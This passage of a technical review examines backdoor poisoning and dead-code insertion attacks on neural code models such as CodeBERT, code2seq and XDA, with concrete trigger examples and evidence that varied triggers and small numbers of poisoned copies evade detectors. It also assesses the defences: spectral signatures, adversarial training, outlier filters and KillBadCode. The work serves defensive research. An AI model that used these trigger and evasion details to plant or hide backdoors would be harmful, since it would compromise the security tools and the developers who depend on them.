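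Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi don't explain the exception. Varying the template may make the poisoned group less compact and move its average less far from the clean one. At 5%, the gap is still large enough to appear among the top ten directions, but at 1% it may fall just short because something else in the Java data, such as the many near-identical getter and setter methods, could account for more of the variance. Results from the same LSTM's context vectors also suggest a threshold. Using these vectors on Java, a defender would find none of the programs with either trigger at 1% poisoning and all of them at 5%. So the fixed template could also go undetected if the defender chose the wrong representation.

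The varied trigger controlled the model's prediction 97.2% of the time in the same setting where the defender found almost none of it. This is possible because a network can base its prediction on a feature that contributes little to the overall variation. A template must therefore meet a stricter condition to leave a spectral signature than to be learned by the model.

### Why raw token counts fail

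Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried applying the same calculation directly to the words in each program, which would let a defender skip the first round of training. They used 10,000 programs, 5% of which contained the fixed trigger. The scores of clean and poisoned programs overlapped when calculated from token counts, but formed two separate groups when calculated from the encoder output.

Averaging the model's input word vectors didn't help either. At 5% poisoning on Java, this method removed 7.5% of all programs, but only 3.2% of those with the fixed trigger and 3.6% of those with the varied one. Removing the same number of programs at random would have caught about twice as many with triggers.

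Functions differ greatly in length and vocabulary, so the main directions of variation in their token counts reflect these differences. The trigger adds only a few common tokens, which have little effect by comparison. But the trigger has a large effect in the trained encoder because it determines the label. Tran and colleagues found the same with images, where the method failed on the original pixels but worked on the later layers of the network.

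This particular use of token counts fails, but a fixed string is not hard to find by other means. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes a test in which three software engineers looked for poisoned functions. They found all of those with a fixed trigger and 88.89% of those with a varied one. One noticed an exception statement he had seen before, then used his editor's search to find the other copies. Another said searching did not work for the varied trigger, so he had to reread the code.

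### Repeating the test on pre-trained models

The LSTM and code2seq are older and smaller than the models that most recent attacks target. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* repeats the experiment with CodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART, another pre-trained code model, using 300,000 Python functions and almost the same two triggers. At 5% poisoning, varying the trigger did not make the attack less successful. Both triggers succeeded every time with all three models, whether the task was to predict a function's name or to summarise the function in a sentence.

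The paper also measures how well spectral signatures work at lower poisoning rates, using vectors from CodeBERT. The table gives the detection rates in per cent when the defender removes 1.5 times as many programs as were poisoned.

| Task | Trigger | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fixed | 92.19 | 88.00 | 93.83 |
| Summaries | Varied | 0.00 | 92.74 | 92.37 |
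| Function names | Fixed | 47.97 | 88.00 | 92.85 |
| Function names | Varied | 0.00 | 21.77 | 91.20 |

(The paper's formula defines the detection rate as the poisoned share of the removed programs. That share can't exceed 67% here, so the figures must be recall.)

As before, both triggers are easy to find at 5% poisoning, and detection fails first on the varied one as the rate falls. The rate at which this happens depends on the setting. For Python function names at 1% poisoning, the method found 21.77% of the varied triggers with CodeBERT, compared with 99.8% in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiment with an LSTM. The programming language therefore can't fully explain the difference between their Java and Python results.

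### How many copies are enough?

Removing most of the poisoned programs may not stop the attack, because a model can learn a trigger from the copies that remain. For code2seq on Java at 5% poisoning, the method removed 96.9% of the programs with the fixed trigger, which left about 800, and the attack then succeeded 2.2% of the time. It removed 96.0% of those with the varied trigger, which left about 1,000, and the attack succeeded 31.6% of the time. At 1% poisoning, it removed 64.5% of the programs with the fixed trigger, which left about 1,750, and the attack still succeeded 88.6% of the time.

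The number of copies seems to matter more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. They observed the same when fine-tuning. Their models generate text and don't classify programs, but the result is a reason not to treat 1% as a safe or natural limit. In a dataset ten times as large, the same number of copies would be 0.1% of the data and, by the variance argument above, harder to find.

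According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, spectral signatures reduced the fixed trigger's success against CodeBERT on function names from 100% to 12.76%. But the defence filters both the training data and the programs that the attacker submits later. With the smaller of the paper's two removal settings, it missed 12.76% of the poisoned training programs, the same percentage as the attack's remaining success rate. This suggests that the retrained model still responded to the trigger whenever a program got past the filter.

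*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) counts only the triggered test programs that get past the filter. In its tests with the usual ten directions and 5% poisoning, the fixed trigger still worked 98.25% of the time and the varied one 100%.

Le and colleagues then tried 28 combinations of settings, varying the number of directions from 1 to 50, the share of programs removed, and the model that supplies the vectors. In six of the nine attacks tested, another combination worked better than the usual one. At 5% poisoning, the best settings reduced the attack's success rate to 28.07% for the fixed trigger and 4.29% for the varied one. At 10%, the fixed trigger had the lower rate, at 42.11% compared with 99.02% for the varied one. They chose these settings after seeing how well each combination stopped the attack, so a defender who doesn't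 know the trigger should expect worse results.

At 1% poisoning, using more directions clearly helped. The attack still succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when Le and colleagues used ten or more directions, and 97.8% when they used three or fewer. This fits the variance argument, since a smaller poisoned group produces a weaker direction that ranks further down the list. They also recommend using fewer directions at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, the average success rates were 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, each with a margin of error of more than ten points.

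Recall was a poor predictor of whether the attack would survive. Across all settings, its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining programs that were clean. This is because recall doesn't account for how many poisoned programs there were to start with. Removing 90% of 50,000 poisoned programs leaves 5,000, five times as many as removing none of 1,000.

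A fixed trigger may also need fewer copies than a varied one. Under the best settings at 5% poisoning, about 0.17% of the remaining programs contained the fixed trigger and 0.31% the varied one, but the fixed trigger was more successful. Le and colleagues saw something similar when they poisoned 1% of the data for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. After removal with 50 directions, less than 0.1% of the remaining programs contained the fixed trigger, but it still worked every time. The varied trigger worked half the time, with about half as many copies left. These comparisons rest on few test programs, as the round figures for Qwen suggest, but they agree with the counting example, where every copy of a fixed trigger repeats the whole string and copies of a varied one repeat only the skeleton.

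### Triggers written by a language model

An attacker can also have a language model write the inserted code instead of using a hand-written skeleton. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compare fixed dead code with code generated by CodeGPT. The fixed triggers in their attack, CodePoisoner, include `int ret_val_ = 1726;`. For the generated insertions, they choose a random statement, give CodeGPT the program up to that point and insert its continuation after the statement, so each poisoned program receives different code.

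They poisoned 2% of the training data for three tasks, only about 440 programs for vulnerability detection. For each task, they attacked CodeBERT and a model trained from scratch. The success rates are in per cent.

| Task | Victim | Fixed dead code | Written by CodeGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | TextCNN | 99.84 | 89.38 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 99.42 | 98.25 |
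| Clone detection | LSTM | 99.88 | 93.04 |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 100 | 97.34 |
| Code repair | Transformer | 99.96 | 100 |
| Code repair | CodeBERT | 99.92 | 100 |

CodeGPT's insertions worked less often than the fixed line on the two small classifiers, by 10.5 percentage points on one and 6.8 on the other. On CodeBERT, the difference was at most 2.7 points. CodeBERT had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary code, which may have made it better at recognising what CodeGPT's insertions have in common.

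Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise CodeGPT's typical output as a whole. As some evidence for this, they found that certain words were frequent in the generated code. Their detector, which searches for influential words, could use these words to find some of the poisoned programs, though far fewer than with a fixed trigger. But part of the attack's success on the two classification tasks may not come from poisoning, because unfamiliar code can also change a clean model's prediction. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 0% for the clean models, but this looks more like a placeholder than a measurement.

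The written insertions are also not necessarily dead code. One example from Li and colleagues calls `mDbHelper.createAccount()`, which would run and might create an account. They accept this because nobody needs to run the training examples. But an attacker who later wants to get a working program past the classifier must insert code that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

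## What a classifier learns when it is trained on insertions

Adversarial training means training a model on altered programs that keep their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the inserted code. The model might have learned to ignore one line of text, any declaration of the same form, or misleading names in general, and it is hard to establish which. What it has learned determines whether the training also helps against insertions that the defender didn't anticipate.

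### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training programs. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each program in the most damaging way allowed:

minimise over w: E [ max over q in Q of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a program and y for its correct label. Q is the set of allowed changes, q(x) is the altered program, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training programs. The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on the current model, and the minimisation outside is the training. Each training step changes the weights and may change which insertion is most damaging, so the defender has to keep rerunning the attack.

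Random augmentation draws the inserted name q at random, which takes less compute than searching for it with an attack. Suppose a vocabulary contains 15,000 names, ten of which mislead the model when inserted into a certain program. A random draw picks one of the ten about once in 1,500 tries, so the model rarely sees an example it can learn from. An attack finds such names far more often. The attack's advantage is smaller when many names mislead the model, as with code2vec.

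A defender can also briefly fine-tune a trained model on altered programs. This is quicker than training from scratch, but the model already relies on names, and a short run leaves little time to change that.

Defenders can't compute the maximum exactly for realistic programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of changes is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method almost certainly doesn't exist. In practice, defenders use the worst change that a quick search finds.

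### Retraining code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tried several of these defences on code2vec. In adversarial training, they minimised the sum of the model's losses on each original program and on the same program after a single step of DAMP's non-targeted attack. This takes about three times as long as normal training. For fine-tuning, they took a trained model and trained it for one more pass over the training set, using only the altered programs. They also trained a model with every variable name replaced by the same "unknown" symbol, so an attacker has no name to choose.

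The table gives the results in per cent, with robustness measured against DAMP's non-targeted attack.

| Version of code2vec | F1 on unaltered methods | Robustness to an inserted declaration | Robustness to renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 22.83 | 6.00 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 99.33 | 68.80 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 31.07 | 13.59 |
| Trained without variable names | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |
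| Vocabulary of 100,000 words, no defence | 98.99 | 19.64 | 2.61 |

Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the dead-code attack from 77.17% to 0.67%, but that of renaming only from 94% to 31.2%. It also worked better against dead code in targeted attacks. Across ten target labels, the retrained model's robustness to inserted declarations was at least 99.97%, while its robustness to renaming ranged from 78.17% to 99.47%.

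Fine-tuning helped little and made one attack easier. Robustness fell from 77.63% to 56.64% when the inserted declaration was meant to produce the label "run". The fine-tuned model also lost the most accuracy on unaltered methods, perhaps because it saw only altered ones in its last training pass.

The F1 scores probably overstate how much the defences reduce performance. Yefet and colleagues calculated them only on methods that the original model had labelled correctly, which is why the original scores 100. Any retrained model will get some of these methods wrong, and the scores leave out methods that it gets right but the original got wrong. The undefended model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words lost about one point in this way, although the smaller vocabulary may account for some of that. The loss of 9.6 points from training without names is too large for this selection effect to explain.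 Names carry information about what a method does, and this model can't use it.

### Ignoring the declaration or relying less on names

The model may have learned to discount the declaration, which could explain the 99.33%. DAMP always put its declarations at the end of the method, and they added the same syntax-tree path each time. Giving that path a low weight could remove much of the attack's effect without making the model any better at handling other kinds of dead code.

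Alternatively, the model may have learned to rely less on any single name and more on the rest of the method. This would also help against renaming, and robustness to renaming did rise from 6% to 68.8%. Renaming also removes one of the method's original words, so a model that relied less on all names equally would still be less robust to renaming than to insertion. The remaining gap between the two attacks is therefore consistent with this explanation.

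Yefet and colleagues say they made the training examples with their non-targeted attack, which renames a variable or, in a variant, inserts a declaration. They don't specify which form they used. If the examples contained only renamed variables, the model was never trained on inserted declarations, and the 99.33% would be good evidence that robustness carries over from one kind of change to another. If the examples included declarations, the model may simply have been trained on the template used in the test.

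The published results fit both explanations. A defender could distinguish between them by training one model only on renamed variables and another only on `int` declarations at the end of the method, then attacking both with a `String` declaration in the middle or an `if (false)` block. This would show how well each kind of training protects against insertions it did not include.

The retrained model may also be less robust than it appears. DAMP tests only a few names, which it picks using the model's gradients. Training can make the gradients worse at finding misleading names without making those names harmless. Testing random names on the retrained model would be a simple check, but Yefet and colleagues report random-name results only for the original model.

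### From single changes to sequences

Ramakrishnan and colleagues train against an attacker who can make several changes in a row. Each change takes one of eight forms, such as renaming a parameter, wrapping the whole method in an error handler, or inserting the `if (false)` block. Most forms have a slot for a word. The attack first applies a sequence of forms with the slots left empty, then uses a version of DAMP's gradient step to fill them. It does this for many sequences and keeps the altered program with the highest loss.

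Eight forms allow 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five changes for each program, far too many to try during training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained their models only on single changes, then attacked them with sequences of five.

Even with single changes, they had to take shortcuts. They prepared the altered programs with empty slots before training began, then refilled the slots once per pass through the data, or once every two passes for the slower model. They also chose the form that did the most damage to each batch as a whole, which may not be the worst form for every program in it. To preserve accuracy on ordinary code, they gave the original programs 40% of the weight in the loss.

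The experiments used code2seq and a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, both trained to predict method names. They compared adversarial training with random augmentation and with an intermediate method that picks the most damaging form of change but fills the slot with a random word. The table gives F1 scores on one of the two Java datasets. Both attacks use gradients to choose the words.

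| Model | Training | Unaltered | One change | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sequence | Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Token sequence | Random augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| Token sequence | Worst form, random word | 38.1 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| Token sequence | Adversarial | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq | Random augmentation | 39.4 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
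| code2seq | Worst form, random word | 40.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| code2seq | Adversarial | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Training on single changes helped against sequences of five changes. Under the five-change attack, the adversarially trained sequence model scored 29.7, three times the ordinary model's score. code2seq improved less and still lost almost half its score. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because a single change to a program can affect many of the paths that code2seq takes as input.

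Random augmentation did not help code2seq and helped the sequence model only moderately. For the sequence model, most of the further improvement came from choosing the most damaging form of change, which raised its score under the one-change attack from 21.4 to 30.1. Using gradients to choose the word added only 2.7 points. For code2seq, the two steps contributed about equally.

Unlike code2vec, these models lost no accuracy on ordinary code. The sequence model's F1 on unaltered methods rose from 32.3 to 37.8. The altered copies may have helped by adding training data, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues had cut each dataset to 150,000 training examples to keep the computation manageable.

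They sampled only ten of the 32,768 sequences for each program, so a more thorough attacker would do somewhat better. When they sampled 50, the adversarially trained sequence model's score fell from 29.7 to 27.4.

The words in the slots and the combinations of changes could be new to the models at test time, but the eight forms were the same as in training. The results are therefore good evidence that a model trained on a template with a slot can handle new words in that slot and several changes at once. They don't show how the model would respond to an unseen form of dead code, such as a block behind a guard that is false by arithmetic.

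### Training on one change and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested how well training on one kind of program change prepares a model for a different kind. They used two datasets and six vulnerability detectors, all based on pre-trained language models. They wrote 11 changes that preserve a program's behaviour, trained each detector with one change at a time, and tested it on programs altered by that change and by each of the other ten.

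Training on the same change restored an average of 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on the other. Training on a different change lowered performance by a further 30.2% and 77.5%, respectively. If these percentages are shares of the original loss, as the definitions of the measures imply, an attack that lowered a detector's performance by 10 points would lower it by only about 3 after training on the same change. After training on a different change, the attack would lower it by about 13 points on the first dataset and almost 18 on the second.

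The extra loss may be partly due to how Risse and Böhme altered the training data. Their procedure, as they define it, applies the change to every training program, so a model trained on an insertion never sees code without it. When that model is tested on a different change, the programs differ from its training data in two ways, because they lack the familiar insertion and include an unfamiliar change. Yefet and colleagues and Ramakrishnan and colleagues both kept the original programs in the training data, which should reduce this problem.

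Earlier studies had found that training on one change could give some protection against another, but the changes were much more alike. Risse and Böhme cite experiments in which models trained on variables renamed using gradients also did better on randomly renamed ones. Their own figures are averages over 110 combinations of training change and test change for each detector, so training on one change could still help against another in some of those combinations. The averages also don't show whether training on one dead-code template helps against another, which matters most to a defender who expects insertions.

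In a second experiment in the same paper, Risse and Böhme collected about 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and half patched versions of the same functions. After training on standard data, none of the six detectors could tell the vulnerable functions from the patched ones, and their average accuracy was worse than random guessing. A patch is often a small edit, such as an added check on the length of an input. A defender who trains a model to ignore small additions should therefore also test that it responds to additions that matter, because a detector that never changed its prediction would be robust to dead code but useless for finding vulnerabilities.

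### Attacking the retrained model again

A model trained on known insertions can also fail against new insertions of the same form. Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues studied models that mark where each function in a compiled program begins and ends (*Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, 2023). Analysts need this information before they can compare functions or examine malware. One of the models, XDA, is a Transformer that reads the program's raw bytes.

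The attack writes a few bytes directly after a function's return instruction. The processor never reaches them, so they are dead code. Bundt and colleagues found effective bytes without using gradients, by looking for patterns that the model often misclassified and testing them in other programs. The same pattern often worked in many programs, so the attack amounts to inserting a fixed template.

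They then added 75 programs containing such patterns to XDA's training data, which already included 7,133 programs, and fine-tuned the model. The new programs were large, so they made up about 11% of the expanded data by size. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row adds to the training data of the row above.

| Training data | Programs without the attack | Attacked programs |
|---|---|---|
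| Ordinary programs | 0.924 | 0.198 |
| Plus programs with harmless padding after functions | 0.935 | 0.338 |
| Plus programs with attack patterns after functions | 0.810 | 0.938 |

Retraining worked very well against the patterns in the training data but made the model worse on programs without them. Bundt and colleagues report a fall from 0.924 to 0.810, but the model scored 0.935 just before the patterns were added, so the loss due to the patterns is slightly larger than reported. This loss may not be typical of ordinary programs. The test programs without the attack were compiled with extra security checks that alter the beginnings of functions, and this set had already been the hardest for XDA.

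The placement of the patterns may have contributed to the loss. They always came right after the end of a function, so they were a useful clue to the boundary XDA had to find. The model may have learned to rely on them and then done worse on programs without them.

Bundt and colleagues then repeated their search on the retrained model. New four-byte patterns reduced its F1 to 0.488 on average, with large differences between programs. Three-byte patterns reduced it to 0.427 and eight-byte patterns to 0.430. The model had learned to handle the patterns it was trained on, but not the general trick of placing unreachable bytes after a return. All three scores are still well above the original 0.198, so the training may have made the attack somewhat harder.

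This is a weaker defence than the objective at the start of this section requires. Bundt and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of past attacks, whereas full adversarial training searches for new patterns as the weights change. Risse and Böhme's procedure also applies changes without searching for the worst one. Both results give good reason to distrust training on a fixed set of insertions, but they don't prove that training with a continuing search would fail in the same way. Such training would take much more computation, and it could still cover only the forms of insertion included in the search.

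### Small differences in construction

Even two versions of the same change can expose different weaknesses. In *Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) attacked 14 clone detectors with 51 kinds of behaviour-preserving changes. They didn't retrain the detectors, so their results describe the weaknesses a defender would have to train away.

One experiment compared two ways of rewriting the loops in contest programs, with the same number of edits in the same places. Turning `for` loops into `while` loops lowered CodeBERT's F1 by 0.90 points, and turning them into `do-while` loops lowered it by 1.06. Although the losses were almost equal, only 38% of the program pairs that CodeBERT newly misclassified under at least one rewrite were newly misclassified under both. Training CodeBERT on only one of these rewrites might therefore leave many of the errors caused by the other.

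ASTNN, which reads the syntax tree, was an exception. It lost 69.79 points under both rewrites and got exactly the same pairs wrong each time. Both rewrites removed whatever it had relied on in the `for` loops, so training on either might well have helped with the other. Xu and colleagues suggest testing this directly by leaving some constructions out of the training data.

The study also compares different forms of dead code, including the unreachable block `if (false) { int t = 0; }` and the sequence `int t = 0; t++; t--;`, which runs but produces a result that nothing uses. Xu and colleagues inserted each at every suitable place in the contest programs and repeated this four times. Either way, a program received about 118 insertions and grew to more than four times its original length. The block lowered F1 by a median of 48.39 points across ten detectors, and the sequence lowered it by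 70.34. Since the number and total length of the insertions were about the same, the difference must come from the inserted code itself. A defender can't assume that a model trained on the block would also ignore the sequence.

Repeating an insertion also strengthens the attack. One round of inserting the bare declaration `int t = 0;` lowered F1 by a median of 1.93 points, but four rounds lowered it by 27.05. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that training on single changes helps against sequences of five, but an attacker willing to make the program look strange can insert far more.

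Adversarial training can teach a model to ignore inserted tokens, but it can't restore original code that long insertions have pushed out of the model's input. CodeBERT reads only a limited number of tokens, which Xu and colleagues estimate at 398 for each program in a pair. Across 46 combinations and amounts of change, about half of the contest-data inputs that had originally fitted within this limit exceeded it after being altered. Of the clone pairs that CodeBERT had originally recognised, it misclassified 15.8% of those pushed over the limit, compared with 8.8% of similar pairs that still fitted.

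## Detecting inserted code before classification

A defender who doesn't want to retrain the classifier can put a detector in front of it. The detector looks for inserted code, then masks it, deletes it or rejects the whole program. It can act on a sign that the code doesn't belong, whereas a compiler pass must prove that code is dead before deleting it.

Published detectors measure how far a name is from the other names in the program, how much a single token affects a model's output, or how much more predictable the code becomes without a token. Some check each program as it arrives for classification. Others search a training set for poisoned examples, which is easier because the same trigger appears many times. Most of the high detection rates come from searching training sets.

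### An outlier filter for names

Yefet and colleagues built a filter for single programs on their way to code2vec. The model represents each name as a vector, and a name chosen to mislead it probably has little to do with the rest of the method. The filter therefore looks for the variable whose vector is farthest from the average of the others:

z* = argmax over z in Var(c) of ‖ (Σ vec(v)) / |Sym(c)| − vec(z) ‖₂

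Here Var(c) contains the variables of program c, Sym(c) contains all its identifiers and literals, and the sum covers every symbol v in Sym(c) except z. As written, the formula divides by one more than the number of terms in the sum, but the text describes an ordinary average. If the distance for z* is greater than a threshold σ, the filter replaces that name with the "unknown" symbol. Otherwise it leaves the program unchanged.

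Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the original names in a method lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their average is (1, 0). An inserted name at (4, 4) differs from this average by (3, 4), a distance of 5. Each original name is closer than that to the average of the other names, so the filter selects the inserted name and masks it if σ is less than 5.

A low threshold masks a name in almost every program, which makes the model robust but less accurate. A high threshold leaves nearly every name unmasked. Yefet and colleagues chose σ = 2.7 on validation data, where it gave about 75% robustness to non-targeted renaming and lowered F1 by about 2%. The table gives their test results in per cent, with robustness measured against non-targeted attacks.

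| Defence | F1 on unaltered methods | Robustness to an inserted declaration | Robustness to renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.83 | 6.00 |
| Outlier filter | 97.92 | 96.73 | 74.35 |
| All variable names masked | 79.98 | 100 | 100 |

The filter did about as well as adversarial training, cost less accuracy and needed no retraining.

Robustness here depends on the final prediction, which may explain much of the gap between the two attacks. Masking an inserted name almost restores the original program, leaving only a declaration with an unknown name, but masking a renamed variable doesn't bring back its original name. The filter could therefore find both changes equally often and still do worse against renaming. Yefet and colleagues don't report how often it picked the right variable.

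In targeted attacks with an inserted declaration, the filtered model was at least 91% robust for nine of the ten target labels. For the tenth, "load", robustness fell slightly, from 86.65% to 85.28%. The filter masks at most one name, so it may sometimes have masked a useful name and left the attacker's in place.

These results also assume an attacker who knows the classifier but not the filter. Yefet and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter and could take it into account when choosing a name.

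### Measuring the influence of each token

Qi and colleagues designed ONION in 2021 to find trigger words in ordinary text. It uses a language model to calculate the text's perplexity, which is low when the words are easy to predict. It then removes each word in turn and gives it the score

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. A high score means that the text is more predictable without the word. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold before the classifier reads the text.

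ONION is better at detecting a single odd word than an inserted statement. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a C function containing the trigger `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`. Every token in the trigger scored below zero, probably because removing one token leaves a broken statement that is even harder to predict. Some ordinary tokens, including `static` and `uint8_t`, scored above zero, so with a threshold of zero, ONION would have deleted them and left the trigger intact.

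Sun and colleagues also adapted ONION to search training sets in which 1% of the programs were poisoned. In a set of C functions for vulnerability detection, ONION flagged 13.92% of the programs with a fixed dead-code trigger but 62.31% of the clean ones. In all eight of their tests with dead code, which covered four tasks and two types of trigger, it flagged a larger share of the clean programs than of the poisoned ones, and so did worse than choosing programs at random.

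Li and colleagues got similar results. ONION flagged 47.1% of the programs with fixed dead code, but only 1.8% of all the programs it flagged were poisoned. If 2% of the training set was poisoned, as in their main attack experiments, selecting programs at random would have given a slightly higher share of poisoned ones.

Their own detector, CodeDetector, instead measures how much tokens influence the classifier. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then uses integrated gradients, a method that scores each input token's contribution to a prediction. Tokens with a normalised score above 0.5 become candidates.

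A token can be influential for good reasons, as the word "sort" is in a sorting method, so CodeDetector tests each candidate again. It inserts the candidate into every program in a test set and measures the model's performance. If the performance is p without the candidate and pᵢ with it, CodeDetector treats the token as a trigger when

(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ t

With a threshold of t = 0.3, a token that lowered accuracy from 60% to 36%, a relative drop of 0.4, would count as a trigger. The defender then removes every training program that contains the token.

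CodeDetector found all the programs with fixed dead code, and 73.5% of the programs it flagged were poisoned. Insertions written by CodeGPT differ from program to program, and CodeDetector found 40.8% of these with a precision of 37.7%. ONION found only 10.5% of them.

Sun and colleagues argue that testing tokens one at a time fails when the model responds to a combination of tokens. They poisoned a clone detector with blocks such as `if (Math.sin(0.52) == -28) throw new Exception("alert")`. Inserting the complete trigger into test programs reduced the model's F1 to almost zero. The most damaging single token, `sin`, lowered F1 by only 0.01, far too little for CodeDetector to detect.

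This doesn't necessarily conflict with the perfect detection of fixed dead code. One of Li and colleagues' fixed triggers is `int ret_val_ = 1726;`, and its unusual variable name may be enough to activate the backdoor. Sun and colleagues also reimplemented CodeDetector and got poor results, but left them out of their paper because they couldn't confirm the implementation with Li and colleagues. The experiment with single tokens is better evidence of the problem than this reimplementation.

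### KillBadCode: adding up the evidence

Sun and colleagues' own detector, KillBadCode, removes tokens one at a time as ONION does, but adds up the results across the whole training set. Its simple language model predicts each token from the three before it, based on how often such sequences occur in clean code. About 2,000 clean programs were enough, and they didn't need labels.

The model's cross-entropy for a program with n tokens is

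e = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁)

which is higher when the code is less predictable. KillBadCode calculates e for a program, then deletes each token in turn and calculates it again. Whenever a deletion lowers the cross-entropy, it records the size of the drop. After processing every program, it adds up the drops for each distinct token and treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers.

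The sum matters because unusual tokens also appear in clean code. Suppose deleting a rare but harmless name lowers the cross-entropy by 0.5 in each of three programs, for a total of 1.5. If deleting a trigger token lowers it by only 0.05 in each of 200 programs, the total is 10. Sun and colleagues found this pattern with their trigger token `rb`. In one program, the ordinary token `hex` had a larger effect than `rb`, but `rb` had a much higher total across the training set.

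KillBadCode then deletes every program that contains one of the ten tokens. Deleting only the tokens would leave programs with the attacker's labels, which are usually wrong.

In tests with 1% of the training data poisoned, KillBadCode found all the programs with dead-code triggers in all four tasks. The varied triggers came from a grammar like the one that Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used. The table shows the percentage of clean programs that KillBadCode removed by mistake and its running times.

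| Task | Clean programs removed, fixed trigger | Clean programs removed, varied trigger | KillBadCode's time | ONION's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 3.03 | 14.88 | 20 min | 23 h 15 min |
| Clone detection | 2.86 | 12.39 | 21 min | 17 h 21 min |
| Code search | 3.10 | 4.69 | 43 min | 43 h 18 min |
| Code repair | 1.53 | 2.67 | 5 min | 31 h 26 min |

Varying the trigger didn't hide it from KillBadCode, but it increased the false positives in every task. A trigger generated from a grammar spreads the evidence over more tokens, many of which presumably also occur in clean programs. CodePoisoner's renaming triggers caused even more false positives, at a rate of up to 23.43%, but BadCode, another renaming attack, caused fewer than the varied dead code. Sun and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 8.30% across all their tests, although the figures in their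 table average about 6.8%.

CodeBERT lost little accuracy when trained on the remaining programs. For vulnerability detection with the varied trigger, it scored 63.12%, compared with 63.50% for a model trained on clean data. The trigger produced the attacker's label 22.48% of the time, close to the 21.35% for the clean model, which sometimes gives that label through ordinary mistakes.

Larger language models were worse detectors. On a dataset poisoned with a single token, the simple model found every poisoned program and flagged 3.81% of the clean ones. CodeLlama, a much larger model trained on code, also found every poisoned program but flagged 92.87% of the clean ones. CodeBERT found only 59.87% of the poisoned programs and flagged 65.24% of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that these larger models use the context of the whole program, so one strange token hardly affects their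 predictions. The simple model uses only the three previous tokens, so a strange one affects its predictions more.

KillBadCode's recall can depend heavily on the tokeniser. When Sun and colleagues split the code with CodeBERT's tokeniser instead of CodeLlama's, recall on vulnerability detection fell from 100% to 8.31% for the fixed trigger and 5.71% for the varied one. They attribute the drop to CodeBERT's coarser tokens. A defender who adapts the method to another language or tokeniser can't assume that the published recall still applies.

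Dead code in clean programs could also cause false alarms, but a small test suggests that it affects the language model's perplexity score differently from inserted dead code. In 20 clean programs, the dead code changed the score by −0.267 on average, while the inserted dead code in 20 poisoned programs changed it by 0.150. Programmers' own dead code usually fits the surrounding code, whereas the inserted blocks were written without regard to it.

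### How many alarms are correct?

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if altered programs are rare. Suppose a share π of all programs is altered. If a detector flags a share r of the altered programs and a share f of the clean ones, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If 1% of a million programs were altered, a text search for a known fixed template might find all 10,000 of them and flag one in 10,000 of the clean programs, which is 99. Of its 10,099 alarms, 99% would be correct. A statistical detector that found 60% of the altered programs and flagged 5% of the clean ones would raise 6,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only 11% would be correct. If 0.1% of the programs were altered, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 91% for the text search and 1% for the statistical detector.

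The same calculation gives KillBadCode a much lower precision than reported. The vulnerability dataset has 21,854 training programs, so about 219 are poisoned at a poisoning rate of 1%. With the varied trigger, KillBadCode removes all of these along with about 3,200 clean programs, so its precision is about 6%. With the fixed trigger, its precision is about 25%. Sun and colleagues list precisions of 85.12% and 95.02%, which can't be right at the stated poisoning rate. Their figures are close to what the precisions would be if half the programs were poisoned.

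Wrongly flagging 15% of clean programs may be acceptable when filtering a training set, since the defender loses some data but the accuracy of the retrained model hardly changes. A service that checks incoming programs can't so easily reject that many clean ones, and a person reviewing the alarms would open about 15 clean programs for every altered one.

### Fixed, varied and program-specific triggers

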